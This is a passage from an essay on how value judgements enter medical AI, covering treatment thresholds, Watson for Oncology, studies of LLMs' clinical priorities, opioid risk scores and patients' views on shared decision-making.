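Even simple formulas contain such judgements. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the estimated glomerular filtration rate, which gauges kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use it to set drug doses and decide who is eligible for a kidney transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for Black patients because this brought it closer to directly measured kidney function. Major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended an equation without race, chosen to balance accuracy with equity. Kidney data could not settle whether a more accurate estimate was worth a longer wait for some patients.

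Developers also choose which outcome to predict. A risk score used to guide statin prescribing predicts heart attacks and strokes but not muscle pain or the nuisance of a daily tablet, so the screen shows numbers only for the events a statin might prevent.

Another choice is how to weigh false alarms against misses. Suppose an AI system reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer. On a sensitive setting, it flags nine of the cancers and 100 healthy women; on a stricter one, it flags seven of the cancers and 30 healthy women. The stricter setting makes 33 errors and the sensitive one 101, so a developer who only wants the highest accuracy will choose the stricter one. But, as with missed melanomas and needless biopsies, the errors are not equally bad, and anyone who thinks finding two more cancers is worth 70 more recalls should prefer the sensitive setting.

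Value judgements are easiest to overlook when software turns a probability into advice, because the cut-off for giving that advice may not appear on the screen.

### How the same 12% supports opposite choices

In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probabilities and values combine in a decision to treat. For the statin patient, let p be the probability of a heart attack or stroke without the tablet. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who would have had one, and H the net harm of treating someone who would not. The expected benefit of treatment is then p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Treating is better than not treating if

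p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of H to B, so nobody has to measure either in absolute units.

Suppose two patients, Ruth and Peter, each have a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke. Ruth considers the benefit of treating someone who would have had one to be nine times as large as the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well. Peter dislikes tablets and worries about muscle pain, so he considers it only four times as large. The table applies each ratio to 100 people at the same risk, counting the harm to one person as one unit.

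| | Ruth | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of harm to benefit (H:B) | 1:9 | 1:4 |
| Treatment threshold | 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% | 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% |
| Benefit to the 12 who would have had an event | 12 × 9 = 108 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| Harm to the 88 who would not | 88 × 1 = 88 | 88 × 1 = 88 |
| Balance | +20: take the statin | −40: do not take it |

Ruth would accept up to nine people taking the tablet unnecessarily for each person who would have a heart attack or stroke without it, and Peter would accept up to four. At a risk of 12%, the number is about seven, so Ruth would take the tablet and Peter would not. They would still choose differently if a more accurate model also put the risk at 12%.

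Software that recommends a statin above 10% risk therefore gives Ruth good advice and Peter bad advice. If the developer raises the cut-off to 20%, the reverse is true. Accuracy still matters, especially for Ruth, whose risk is close to her threshold. If her true risk were 9%, the tablet would not be worth taking for her, whereas Peter's choice would change only if his true risk were above 20%.

The formula leaves out a lot. B is an average, because a statin prevents only some heart attacks and strokes, and people who still have one bear the burden of taking the tablet without the benefit. The formula treats a mild stroke and a fatal heart attack as the same event, and ignores whether it happens next year or in nine years. It assumes that people judge a gamble by its average result, though many would give up a lot to avoid a small chance of disaster. It also allows only two options, but Peter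 could try the tablet for three months and stop if his muscles ache.

Few people could say whether their own ratio is 1:4 or 1:9. Researchers can measure how much people value different states of health, but Yu and colleagues note that the methods take time and that the answers depend on how the questions are framed. The formula is more useful for showing what Ruth and Peter disagree about than for calculating what either should do.

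### Who should set the cut-off?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch and three colleagues argued in 2022 that developers should not set one probability cut-off for all patients. Their main example is breast screening. Many systems that read scans calculate a probability of cancer, but the developer can have them show only a message such as "recall recommended" when the probability exceeds, say, 70%. Women differ in how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, so Birch and colleagues argue that the software should either give the clinician the probability or adjust its recommendation to the patient's values and tolerance of risk.

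They also surveyed US patient-advocacy groups. Most respondents worried that a human reader or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan, or handle it without considering their values.

Radiologists who read screening mammograms also decide which women to recall, usually without asking them how they feel about false alarms. This problem predates software, but software can apply one cut-off to every woman in a screening programme, whereas radiologists' cut-offs at least vary. Software can also vary the cut-off openly from patient to patient, which a radiologist would find hard to do consistently.

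A clinician who is shown the probability may still apply a personal cut-off rather than one based on the patient's values. Patients can't always supply a cut-off themselves. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, and so cannot weigh it against a missed cancer. Some patients have no preference or would rather not state one, so the software still needs a sensible default. Somebody has to choose that default, and if most patients never state a preference, it will set the cut-off for most of them.

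### Watson for Oncology and the charge of paternalism

A ranked list of treatments can contain a similar hidden choice. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised cancer doctors. Watson took the patient's details from the medical record and asked the doctor to check them. It drew on more than 300 journals, more than 200 textbooks and training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival statistics.

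McDougall argues that an AI system that ranks treatments by a value the patient did not choose could return medicine to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role. Because the ranking looks like a factual finding, the doctor and patient may not notice that it contains a value judgement.

McDougall describes Watson's underlying value as maximising lifespan, but the measure it uses, disease-free survival, is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. A treatment can therefore rank highly because it delays a recurrence, even if it doesn't lengthen life. A patient would have to know this to object to the ranking, which supports her complaint that the value was hidden.

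Doctor and patient can still discuss the patient's values once they have the list, but McDougall argues that this reduces the patient to reacting to an order somebody else has set. She thinks the patient's values should shape the order from the start, though she admits that doctors without computers often fall short of this too.

Her remedy is "value-flexible" design, in which the ranking changes with the patient's goals. A patient with terminal cancer who values comfort over a longer life would see a different ranking from one who wants to live as long as possible. She contrasts this with value-sensitive design, an established approach in which developers consider human values throughout their work but tend to focus on a community's shared values. She cites as a precedent an urban planning simulation that let people with conflicting priorities state what mattered to them and judge the alternatives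 accordingly. She leaves open how a medical version would handle priorities that change as an illness progresses.

Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* raises three objections to this argument. The first is that the argument confuses AI with machine learning, which makes Watson sound more threatening than it is. The second is that it underestimates how well machine learning could personalise treatment, and so should not depend on one version of one company's product. The third is that it fails to distinguish advice from decisions. Watson supplies evidence-based advice, he argues, and respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in producing the advice.

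The objection about terminology is weak, because a hidden value in a ranking matters just as much whatever the technology is called. On personalisation, Di Nucci largely concedes McDougall's case by agreeing that Watson must take account of patients' values. Di Nucci thinks Watson is better placed to do so than overworked oncologists, but that is a prediction about what such systems could do, and McDougall was criticising what Watson did.

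The distinction between advice and decisions is more serious. Doctors have always offered ranked options, and a doctor who recommends surgery has not made the patient's choice. But Di Nucci softened the distinction in a later book chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*, written with Jensen and Tupasela. They observe that Watson supported the doctor's task partly by doing it, since it produced its own prioritised list. They describe a continuum from giving Watson very little influence to giving it full control. A clinic's place on that continuum depends on how readily its doctors defer.

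IBM promoted Watson partly on the grounds that it usually agreed with doctors. In one study that Di Nucci and colleagues examine, Watson agreed with experts in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases. They note that IBM funded the study, and that it counted a case as agreement if the experts' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber groups. In another study, agreement was 83% overall, and some of the disagreement arose because local oncologists preferred non-US guidelines, especially for stomach cancer. Neither percentage measures whether the treatment suited the patient. If oncologists tend to favor survival over quality of life more strongly than their patients do, a system that agrees with them perfectly will also give survival more weight than the patients would.

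Di Nucci ends by worrying that if Watson's calculations included the patient's point of view, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence that such systems are good at handling patients' values, but the risk is real. A patient who sees chemotherapy ranked third should be able to tell whether it ranks there because it works poorly or because she said she hated nausea. Software could avoid the confusion by showing each treatment's predicted outcomes first, then the ranking and the weights that produced it.

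In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replies that she was not predicting a technological apocalypse. She argues that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making, and that bioethicists should examine them critically.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute more precise and open to evidence. They borrow the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which roughly concerns how people reach their decisions, and practical autonomy, which concerns whether they can act on them. The way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, since a colour-coded list could steer a patient even when every option is available. The way it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy, since a system that never learned about a treatment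 could leave the patient without that option, however neutrally it presents the others.

They also propose measuring value-congruence, a concept from research on patient decision aids, which is how closely people's choices match what they say matters to them. Researchers could ask patients about their priorities, let some of them decide with Watson's ranking and others without it, and compare how often the choices matched those priorities. If patients who put quality of life first chose the harshest regimen more often when it headed the list, that would be evidence for McDougall's argument. Because a ranking might also change what patients say they value, researchers would have to ask about priorities before anyone saw the list.

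Gerdes challenges the assumption that a ready-made ranking weakens autonomy. A patient given an unordered list may have to compare treatments two at a time, which means 15 comparisons for six treatments. A patient exhausted by illness may give up and ask the doctor to choose. Gerdes argues that a ranking makes the information manageable, so the patient can re-rank the options by her own values.

Saving effort is a good reason to rank treatments but a weaker reason to offer only one ranking. Gerdes suggests the order could reflect what a rational person would consider in their best interest, but rational people disagree about these choices. Women with early breast cancer, for example, disagree about whether to have a mastectomy or a lumpectomy. Two short lists, one ordered by survival and the other by side effects, would save nearly as much effort and show where the two rankings conflict.

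### What an LLM's advice favours

Watson's critics could name the measure behind its rankings, but an LLM has no single measure of this kind. Values enter through the texts that developers choose for training, and then through the people who write and rank sample answers to improve the model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues report that only about 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Values can also enter through instructions that a hospital, vendor or user gives the finished model.

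To illustrate the effect of instructions, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short for no known reason. Growth hormone would mean daily injections for two years and might add little or nothing to his adult height. They instructed GPT-4 to respond as the boy's doctor, as an insurance company and as his parents. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports that its assessments of risk and benefit differed, though the medical facts were the same. The demonstration used one case and a model released in 2023, so it shows that such instructions can change the advice but not how often they do.

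The instruction may be in a part of the software that neither clinician nor patient can see. Di Palma and colleagues therefore want clinicians to be able to question the objective behind a result as well as the result itself. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* raises a similar concern about choosing a system, since a model could make choices that most insurers would make but most patients would not. It describes a proposed "Values In the Model" label, which would report how a system behaves on test cases where the decision depends on values.

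The wording of a question can change a model's advice even when the prompt doesn't tell it to take sides. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. A hospital team had recommended observation in 49 cases and intervention in 18. The researchers presented each case in four ways, including a third-person description and an account in the patient's own voice.

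All three models most often advised against treatment, however the researchers framed the case. They always gave a firm recommendation when the case was described in the third person, but all three sometimes hedged when the patient was speaking. Claude hedged in 13 of the 67 cases when the patient expressed anxiety about treatment, while ChatGPT hedged in at most one. All three also recommended clipping, an operation to close off the bulge, much less often when the patient was speaking. With third-person descriptions, ChatGPT and Gemini had each recommended it in 17 cases and Claude in nine.

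A neurosurgeon who types in a case summary may therefore get different advice than a patient who asks about the same aneurysm at home. Less surgery might suit some of these patients, but asking in the first person doesn't show that a patient prefers it. An anxious patient may want the aneurysm treated as soon as possible.

### Measuring the priorities of models and doctors

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) inferred models' values from their choices in 50 clinical dilemmas. The researchers wrote the dilemmas with the help of an LLM, and physicians reviewed them. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options and involved a conflict between at least two of four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. One dilemma was whether to keep a psychiatric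 patient in hospital involuntarily, which would promote beneficence and nonmaleficence but violate autonomy and justice.

Twelve LLMs answered each case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each once. The researchers scored each option +1 for a principle it promoted, −1 for one it violated and 0 otherwise, then calculated the difference between the two options' scores on each principle. They found the four weights that best predicted a model's choices from those differences and converted them to percentage shares, so a model that weighted all four principles equally would have 25% for each.

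Autonomy received 43.7% in the physicians' pooled choices. It received between 6.1% and 12.8% in four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro), whose overall profiles were further from the physicians' pooled profile than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range.

These percentages are less exact than they look, because they depend on which principles each option was scored as promoting or violating. When other physicians rescored the options, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new scores, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for just six of the 12 models. The comparison between models changed less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres. OpenAI funded part of the research.

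The models were also very consistent. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, including cases that divided the physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of physicians chose the same option. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that a model's answers varied more where the physicians disagreed more.

Consistency is not in itself a fault. Each physician answered only once, and a doctor with firm views might also give the same answer ten times. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another, whereas a hospital that installs one model applies the same priorities to every patient. Its clinicians might correct for this if they noticed it, but the models' explanations can make it hard to notice because they usually mentioned values on both sides of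 a dilemma before recommending the same option again.

### Does telling the model what the patient wants change its advice?

Basu tested this with four models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each received a cancer case and a chest discomfort case. Each case came once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, different each time, such as a wish to put quality of life before length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

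Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the patient's statements about them moved the ratings by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. (The paper also gives this as 3% to 7%, which does not match its own index.) Statements about tolerating risk had the largest effect, and statements about autonomy the smallest. The ratings moved in the direction the patient's statement implied in every comparison for DeepSeek-R1, but in only 62.5% of comparisons for Gemini.

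When the patient stated no preference, the average rating was 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for both Claude and Gemini. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the average amount by which any model changed its rating in response to what the patient said. In these two cases, the hospital's choice of model could have affected the advice more than the patient's preferences did.

This was a pilot with one run per combination, and nobody checked the models' ratings of their own advice against a clinician's. Two models might give the same recommendation and rate it differently. A small shift can also be correct, because a patient with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever he thinks about side effects. To tell whether a model gives a preference too little weight, researchers would need clinicians and patients to judge how much each statement should change the plan.

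Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond more to the patient's values. The share of shifts in the expected direction rose from 50% to 62.5% when the model had to score each treatment against several criteria, or to disclose its default leaning, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Asking it to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced its response to them.

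A phrase such as "given your wish to avoid side effects" in an AI's output is poor evidence that the wish affected the recommendation. A clinician could check by entering the same case with the opposite preference. If the recommendation stays the same, either the medical facts leave little room for choice or the model gave the preference too little weight. The clinician has to work out which before presenting the advice as tailored to the patient.

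## What does a patient lose when the clinician defers?

If a clinician can't tell whether an AI recommendation reflects the patient's wishes, she can't tell the patient either. The clinician may defer to it anyway, and the treatment may work well. But the patient may not learn the reasons for it, get a fair hearing for their own account of their health, or get to consider alternatives, and their doctor may no longer be free to make an exception for them. These losses can occur separately, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

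### Reasons the clinician cannot pass on

A patient who agrees to an MRI scan needs to know roughly how the scan works and what the risks are, but doesn't need to understand the physics. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that informed consent requires the same kind of information about AI-based decision support, and that doctors can't give it if the system is opaque. They define explainability as whatever allows a person to reconstruct why a system made a particular prediction, and conclude that leaving it out of these systems threatens core ethical values in medicine.

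They ask that, at a minimum, a doctor be able to say what information the system takes in, what it produces, and how it learned from examples to get from one to the other. For the statin patient, this explanation might take two sentences. It would tell the patient what kind of tool produced the 12%, but not why their own figure is 12% rather than 6%.

Amann and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it gave a particular result, and compare both with what doctors know about laboratory tests. Doctors understand the general chemistry behind a blood test but can't explain why one sample gave the result it did. AI systems can often show which features of a patient's data influenced a prediction. Individual results from some AI systems are therefore easier to explain than those from tests that patients agree to every day, so the lack of such an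 explanation can't be enough to invalidate consent.

The explanation can still matter when the system is wrong. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai Hospital that seemed very good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays, but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for intensive-care patients. It performed much worse elsewhere. A doctor who told a patient that the model had detected something worrying in their lungs would have given them a false explanation.

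Even a correct list of the features that influenced a model's output may not answer the patient's question. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses an invented patient, Alice, who hopes to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy fits that wish, but a black-box system might recommend palliative care. The system might estimate that chemotherapy would not give her enough time, or it might put more weight on her comfort than she does. Bob can't tell which is true from knowing what the developers trained it to optimise. If he defers, he risks acting paternalistically even if the advice suits Alice, because she never learns that it does. She needs to know whether chemotherapy is likely to keep her alive until the birth, which she could not learn from a diagram of the network.

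These are arguments about what patients are owed. Neither paper measures whether patients understand less when their clinician follows an opaque system than when she follows her own judgement, which she may not explain either.

### When a score outweighs the patient's own account

In July 2020, a 32-year-old psychology student in Michigan went to hospital in excruciating pain. Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) calls her Kathryn. She had endometriosis, in which cells like those of the womb lining grow elsewhere in the body, and she could usually control the pain with opioid tablets. The hospital gave her opioids but discharged her a couple of days later, while she was still unwell. The only explanation she got was that some risk scores in her chart were very high. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her, and pharmacies refused to serve her.

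The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi centres two papers on this case. Pozzi (2023) explains in *Automated opioid risk scores* that the scores came from NarxCare, a commercial product that rates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. NarxCare builds on prescription drug monitoring programmes, electronic databases that have tracked prescriptions for controlled drugs in the United States since the 1990s. Its owner, Bamboo Health, does not disclose how it calculates the scores. Pozzi, citing the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, lists some of the factors: how far patients travel to a doctor or pharmacy, how many prescribers they have, how they pay, whether they have a criminal record, and whether they have experienced sexual abuse. Someone who lives in a remote area or has several illnesses can therefore look like someone going from doctor to doctor in search of drugs.

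Kathryn knew she had never misused opioids. She eventually worked out that the likely reason for the score was her sick pets, which needed strong medicines. But she found no way to clear her record and kept struggling to find a doctor who would prescribe what she needed.

KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a similar report from another patient, Elizabeth Amirault. In 2022 she was in severe pain at an Indiana hospital, waiting for an MRI scan before a hip replacement. She recalls a nurse practitioner saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of the score.

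Pozzi describes what happened to Kathryn as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. For example, a doctor might take a woman's pain less seriously because of a belief that women exaggerate. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians use the opioid score as a "marker of trustworthiness", a sign of whether to believe someone. Being a gentleman was such a marker in seventeenth-century England. These markers matter most when the doctor has little other evidence. An X-ray can confirm a broken arm, but often the only evidence of chronic pain is what the patient says.

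The other form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, women who had it often felt ashamed of failing as mothers. Pozzi argues that the opioid score creates a similar problem by giving "high risk" a meaning that depends partly on travel distances and payment methods and that neither doctor nor patient can inspect or correct. This part of the argument is less convincing, since Kathryn was confused mainly because nobody had told her about the score. If the hospital had shown it to her and let her correct the record, she would have understood her situation well enough without any new concept.

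The charge of testimonial injustice is stronger, but it depends on how good the score is. Pozzi accepts that a doctor with valid reasons may doubt what a patient says. Bamboo Health's *Peer Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution* cites an independent study that found NarxCare to be an effective "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". But screening identifies people who need a closer look, so that result would justify asking Kathryn about her prescriptions, and perhaps hearing about the pets, but not sending her home. The company says that nobody should deny a patient medication solely because of its scores.

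*External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested a different product, an opioid risk score that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, builds into its software. The study covered 704,764 primary care patients in three US health systems. The model ranked patients well. Given one patient who went on to abuse opioids or overdose and one who didn't, it would give the first a higher score about 81% of the time. But the outcome was rare, and only about 7% of the patients with high scores had it, so a clinician who assumed that every high score was right would have been wrong about the other 93%. The model also missed most of the patients who did abuse opioids or overdose. NarxCare's figures may be different, but any score for a rare outcome can rank patients well and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

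Kathryn's doctors may have believed her and turned her away anyway. Pozzi notes that doctors who prescribe opioids to flagged patients risk being labelled overprescribers and could lose their licence. In a commentary on Pozzi's argument, Burns describes the prescriber as having to balance the patient's credibility against the score, but a frightened prescriber may not weigh them at all. More accurate scores would help a patient whose doctor doubts her more than one whose doctor fears an investigation.

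Pozzi cites interviews and surveys of clinicians, which are the best evidence that records can displace a patient's account. Some physicians kept the prescription database report secret from patients, which one called "a cat and mouse thing". Others used it to confront patients they suspected of lying. In another study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe for new patients with worrying records unless they could verify an acute condition. But these studies date from 2014 to 2017, rely on what clinicians said they did, and concern prescription reports in general rather than machine-learning scores. A list of prescriptions may be enough to make a doctor stop listening to a patient, and nobody has shown how much a computed score adds to that effect.

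Pozzi's most important point is that the software makes the problem harder to escape. A patient who meets one prejudiced doctor can hope that another will notice the mistake, but Kathryn had the same score wherever she went.

A low score can also lead staff to disregard what a patient tells them. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to an emergency department asking for help with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model predicts that the patient is unlikely to need urgent care, partly because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer them back to their usual clinic. The clinic may well be the better place for this patient, but staff would need to examine the patient to know.

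### Alternatives that never come up

A clinician can believe a patient and give good reasons for a treatment without mentioning an alternative. For example, *The Ethical Implications of Shared Medical Decision Making* (Shahar, 2021) describes a 1981 study in which a significant minority of people preferred radiation to surgery for cancer of the larynx because it would preserve their speech, even if it slightly lowered their chance of surviving five years. Shahar says that doctors had not originally offered these patients radiation or compared it with surgery for them.

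No computer was involved, but a system that recommended only the treatment with the best survival would produce the same result, and a clinician who deferred to it would have no reason to mention the other treatment. The patient could refuse surgery, but that takes much more courage than choosing between two treatments the doctor has described as reasonable. The patient would have to object to both the doctor and the software, and may believe that the only alternative is no treatment.

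So far, the reasons to expect this loss are arguments and examples from care without AI. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by recording consultations with and without an AI recommendation and counting the options that clinicians mention.

### A doctor who can depart from the default

*Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that doctors have discretion only for the patient's sake. If so, a doctor who always follows the software has given up discretion she held for the patient.

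Most patients would not notice that a clinician had deferred to the software, because the default suits most people. The patients who lose are those whose circumstances the developers didn't foresee, such as someone who is recommended physiotherapy in a flat but can't climb the stairs to it. They need someone with the authority to say the usual plan won't work. In the opioid case, doctors formally kept that authority, but Pozzi argues that they could not exercise it independently of the score. She regards them as victims of the system too, since they answer for decisions they had little power to influence. Doctors may find it easier to make exceptions elsewhere, because few other kinds of clinical software come with the threat of losing a licence.

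McDougall and others describe such losses as a return of paternalism. In the ordinary sense, a paternalistic doctor acts in a patient's best interests against the patient's expressed preference. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, towards people who lack the capacity or information to judge their own interests, from hard paternalism, towards people who are competent and informed. Giving a blood transfusion to a competent adult who has refused one would be hard paternalism.

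"AI paternalism" is a newer and looser term. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes a definition of it as independent decision-making by AI with little or no participation by the patient, and describes deeper analyses as rare. Since software seldom treats anyone by itself, AI paternalism is most likely to occur when a clinician adopts the software's recommendation without asking the patient. In the older kind of paternalism, the doctor often knows what the patient wants and overrides it, whereas a doctor who defers to AI may never have asked, and may believe she is only passing on a finding. The decision may also reflect the values of developers the patient will never meet.

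The opioid scores are hardly paternalistic, since paternalism is at least meant to serve the patient's own good. Pozzi, again following Oliva, says that the opioid system counts as effective if doctors write fewer prescriptions, whether or not their patients end up in more pain.

In *Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship*, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) suggest, as Di Palma and colleagues do, that the consultation may be becoming a triad of doctor, patient and AI. They see a role for AI in shared decisions, but warn that some ways of implementing it may foster paternalism instead. They want attention paid to the doctor's autonomy as well as the patient's, which makes sense if the patient depends on the doctor to question the software.

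### What patients say they want

In interviews, many patients expressed these worries, though most were imagining AI rather than describing care they had received. For *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people with two or more long-term conditions in the English West Midlands. Fourteen were 60 or older, and 14 were White British. Before the interview, each received the story of "Janet", a fictional patient who needed an antidepressant, and a mock-up of a screen comparing how different drugs might affect her depression and her other conditions.

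Most participants wanted to help make decisions about their care, and many found the tool useful. One man asked whether doctors might feel pressure to conform to the algorithm, and feared that it would overlook a patient's social, physical and psychological circumstances. Others wondered about the influence of drug companies, or whether the tool's real purpose was to save money. But one woman thought the screen might remind a doctor about a kidney problem he had forgotten. The mock-up was a static PDF, so participants were describing what they expected from the tool. They had all taken part in an earlier round of interviews about AI, and 10 of the 28 people who had agreed to be contacted again did not take part, so the group was probably more interested in the subject than usual.

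*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on participants who had more at stake. It draws on 36 telephone interviews with patients of a German transplant centre whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly, 21 of which included a support person such as a spouse. The centre was studying a system that predicts the risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days. In 28 interviews (78%), participants feared that AI would make care less personal. They wanted physicians to keep the final decision. Asked whether AI should make decisions about his treatment, a 71-year-old man answered, "together with the doctor, yes—on its own, no".

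Some of them also thought that AI might seem more attentive than a doctor short of time. The 78% comes from open conversations at one centre, at the start of a two-year study, so it is a poor guide to how common the fear is among patients generally. It also does not show whether care became less personal once doctors had the system.

These patients wanted the doctor to decide, which doesn't mean they wanted to decide for themselves. In *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?*, Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024) studied more directly how much control people would give to AI. They wrote an interactive story about a pregnancy with a risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Twelve women who had been pregnant in the previous three years completed the story and discussed their choices in an interview. Another 15 completed it online. The reader had to decide at week 20 whether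 to take a supplement to lower the risk, and at week 30 whether to deliver the baby early. She could decide without AI, ask it for predictions, let it recommend an option, or let it decide almost by itself.

Preferences varied between people and situations, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they may also change over time. They suggest involving patients in setting the level of AI assistance and in reviewing it later. The study had 27 participants and used a fictional pregnancy, so it can't establish which level most women would choose, but it shows why a clinic can't safely assume that one level suits everybody. A clinician who accepts every recommendation also changes the level, in effect letting the AI decide without telling a patient who may have agreed only to its advice.

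### Was the decision shared before the computer came?

There is little direct evidence on how AI changes the patient's part in a consultation. *AI and Patient Autonomy in Clinical Decision Making* summarises a systematic review of work published from 2010 to mid-2025, which found only 14 eligible studies. The evidence that patients lose credibility comes from patients' stories and clinicians' reports about prescription databases. The claims that patients lose understanding, options and an advocate have so far rested mostly on arguments from principles, hypothetical cases and patients' expectations.

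Shared decision-making can be rare even without AI. Shahar cites a study of 1,057 taped encounters with 59 primary care physicians and 65 surgeons. Only 9% met the researchers' criteria for complete, informed decision-making, which included discussing the nature of the intervention. The study is from 1999 and practice may have improved, but several of the British patients still felt that doctors imposed decisions on them. One, aged 79, said that doctors tell patients to take medicines without the patients being sure what they do. Patients who would not have shared in a decision anyway do not lose that role when their doctor defers to software. But deference could make the habit of leaving patients out harder to break, by giving a hurried doctor a seemingly better reason not to ask them.

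Some patients are also happy to be guided. A 68-year-old man told Spurway and colleagues that he would rely completely on the doctor for a rash, but would want to consider all the implications of a knee replacement. He loses very little if the doctor follows a good program in treating the rash. He loses more if the doctor defers to one on the knee replacement, because the right choice depends on his own preferences.

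Shahar goes further and argues that it is unethical to leave patients and doctors without computers for such decisions. He compares refusing computational help to listening to a patient's heart through their clothes. People, including doctors, are bad at estimating probabilities, he says. In one line of research, physicians misread test results and estimated the chance of cancer at about ten times the true figure. Teaching may not be enough, because doctors taught to estimate the likelihood of a streptococcal throat infection more accurately did not change their treatment decisions. Doctors also struggle to find out what patients value, and neither doctors nor patients can reliably combine many probabilities and preferences in their heads.

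He is especially critical of informed consent, which he thinks can be worse than paternalism if it leaves a patient alone with a calculation that nobody could do unaided. This seriously challenges the view that keeping AI out of the consultation protects the patient. A woman has not made an informed choice if the cancer risk she discussed was overstated tenfold, even if the conversation was long and respectful.

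But the computer Shahar proposes is very different from the one that troubled Kathryn. He would use it only for decisions that are not urgent and have more than one option, where doctors know the likely outcomes and the patient's preferences can be established and might change the choice. The doctor selects the options and a suitable model, and oversees how the patient's values are established. The computer combines those values with the probabilities of the outcomes. The doctor then explains the result and varies the inputs to see whether it changes. For Ruth, whose risk was only just above her threshold for a statin, varying the inputs would show how easily the advice could change.

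This is an argument for using AI, but it does not justify a clinician adopting a recommendation before anyone has asked the patient. Shahar's triad, which has the same three members as Lorenzini's, depends on the doctor and patient being able to examine what the computer has done. He overstates the computer's role when he calls it objective, since somebody has to choose which outcomes to include and how to ask about them. He cites research showing that people choose differently depending on whether a doctor describes the same treatment in terms of survival or death. If the software records a preference that came from the wording of a question, the patient may find the result unusually hard to dispute, because it appears to be based on her own values. The doctor could ask the question with the opposite framing before relying on the answer.

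## What must patients be told, and who answers for the decision?

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends that a man with prostate cancer have his prostate removed. She explains the operation and its risks, which include impotence and incontinence, and he agrees. She does not mention that an AI system recommended surgery over active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer instead of operating straight away. The system based its recommendation on his age, tumour size and other details in his health record. Cohen asks whether the man has given informed consent, and whether the doctor would have wronged him by overruling the system without telling him.

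### When consent law requires disclosure

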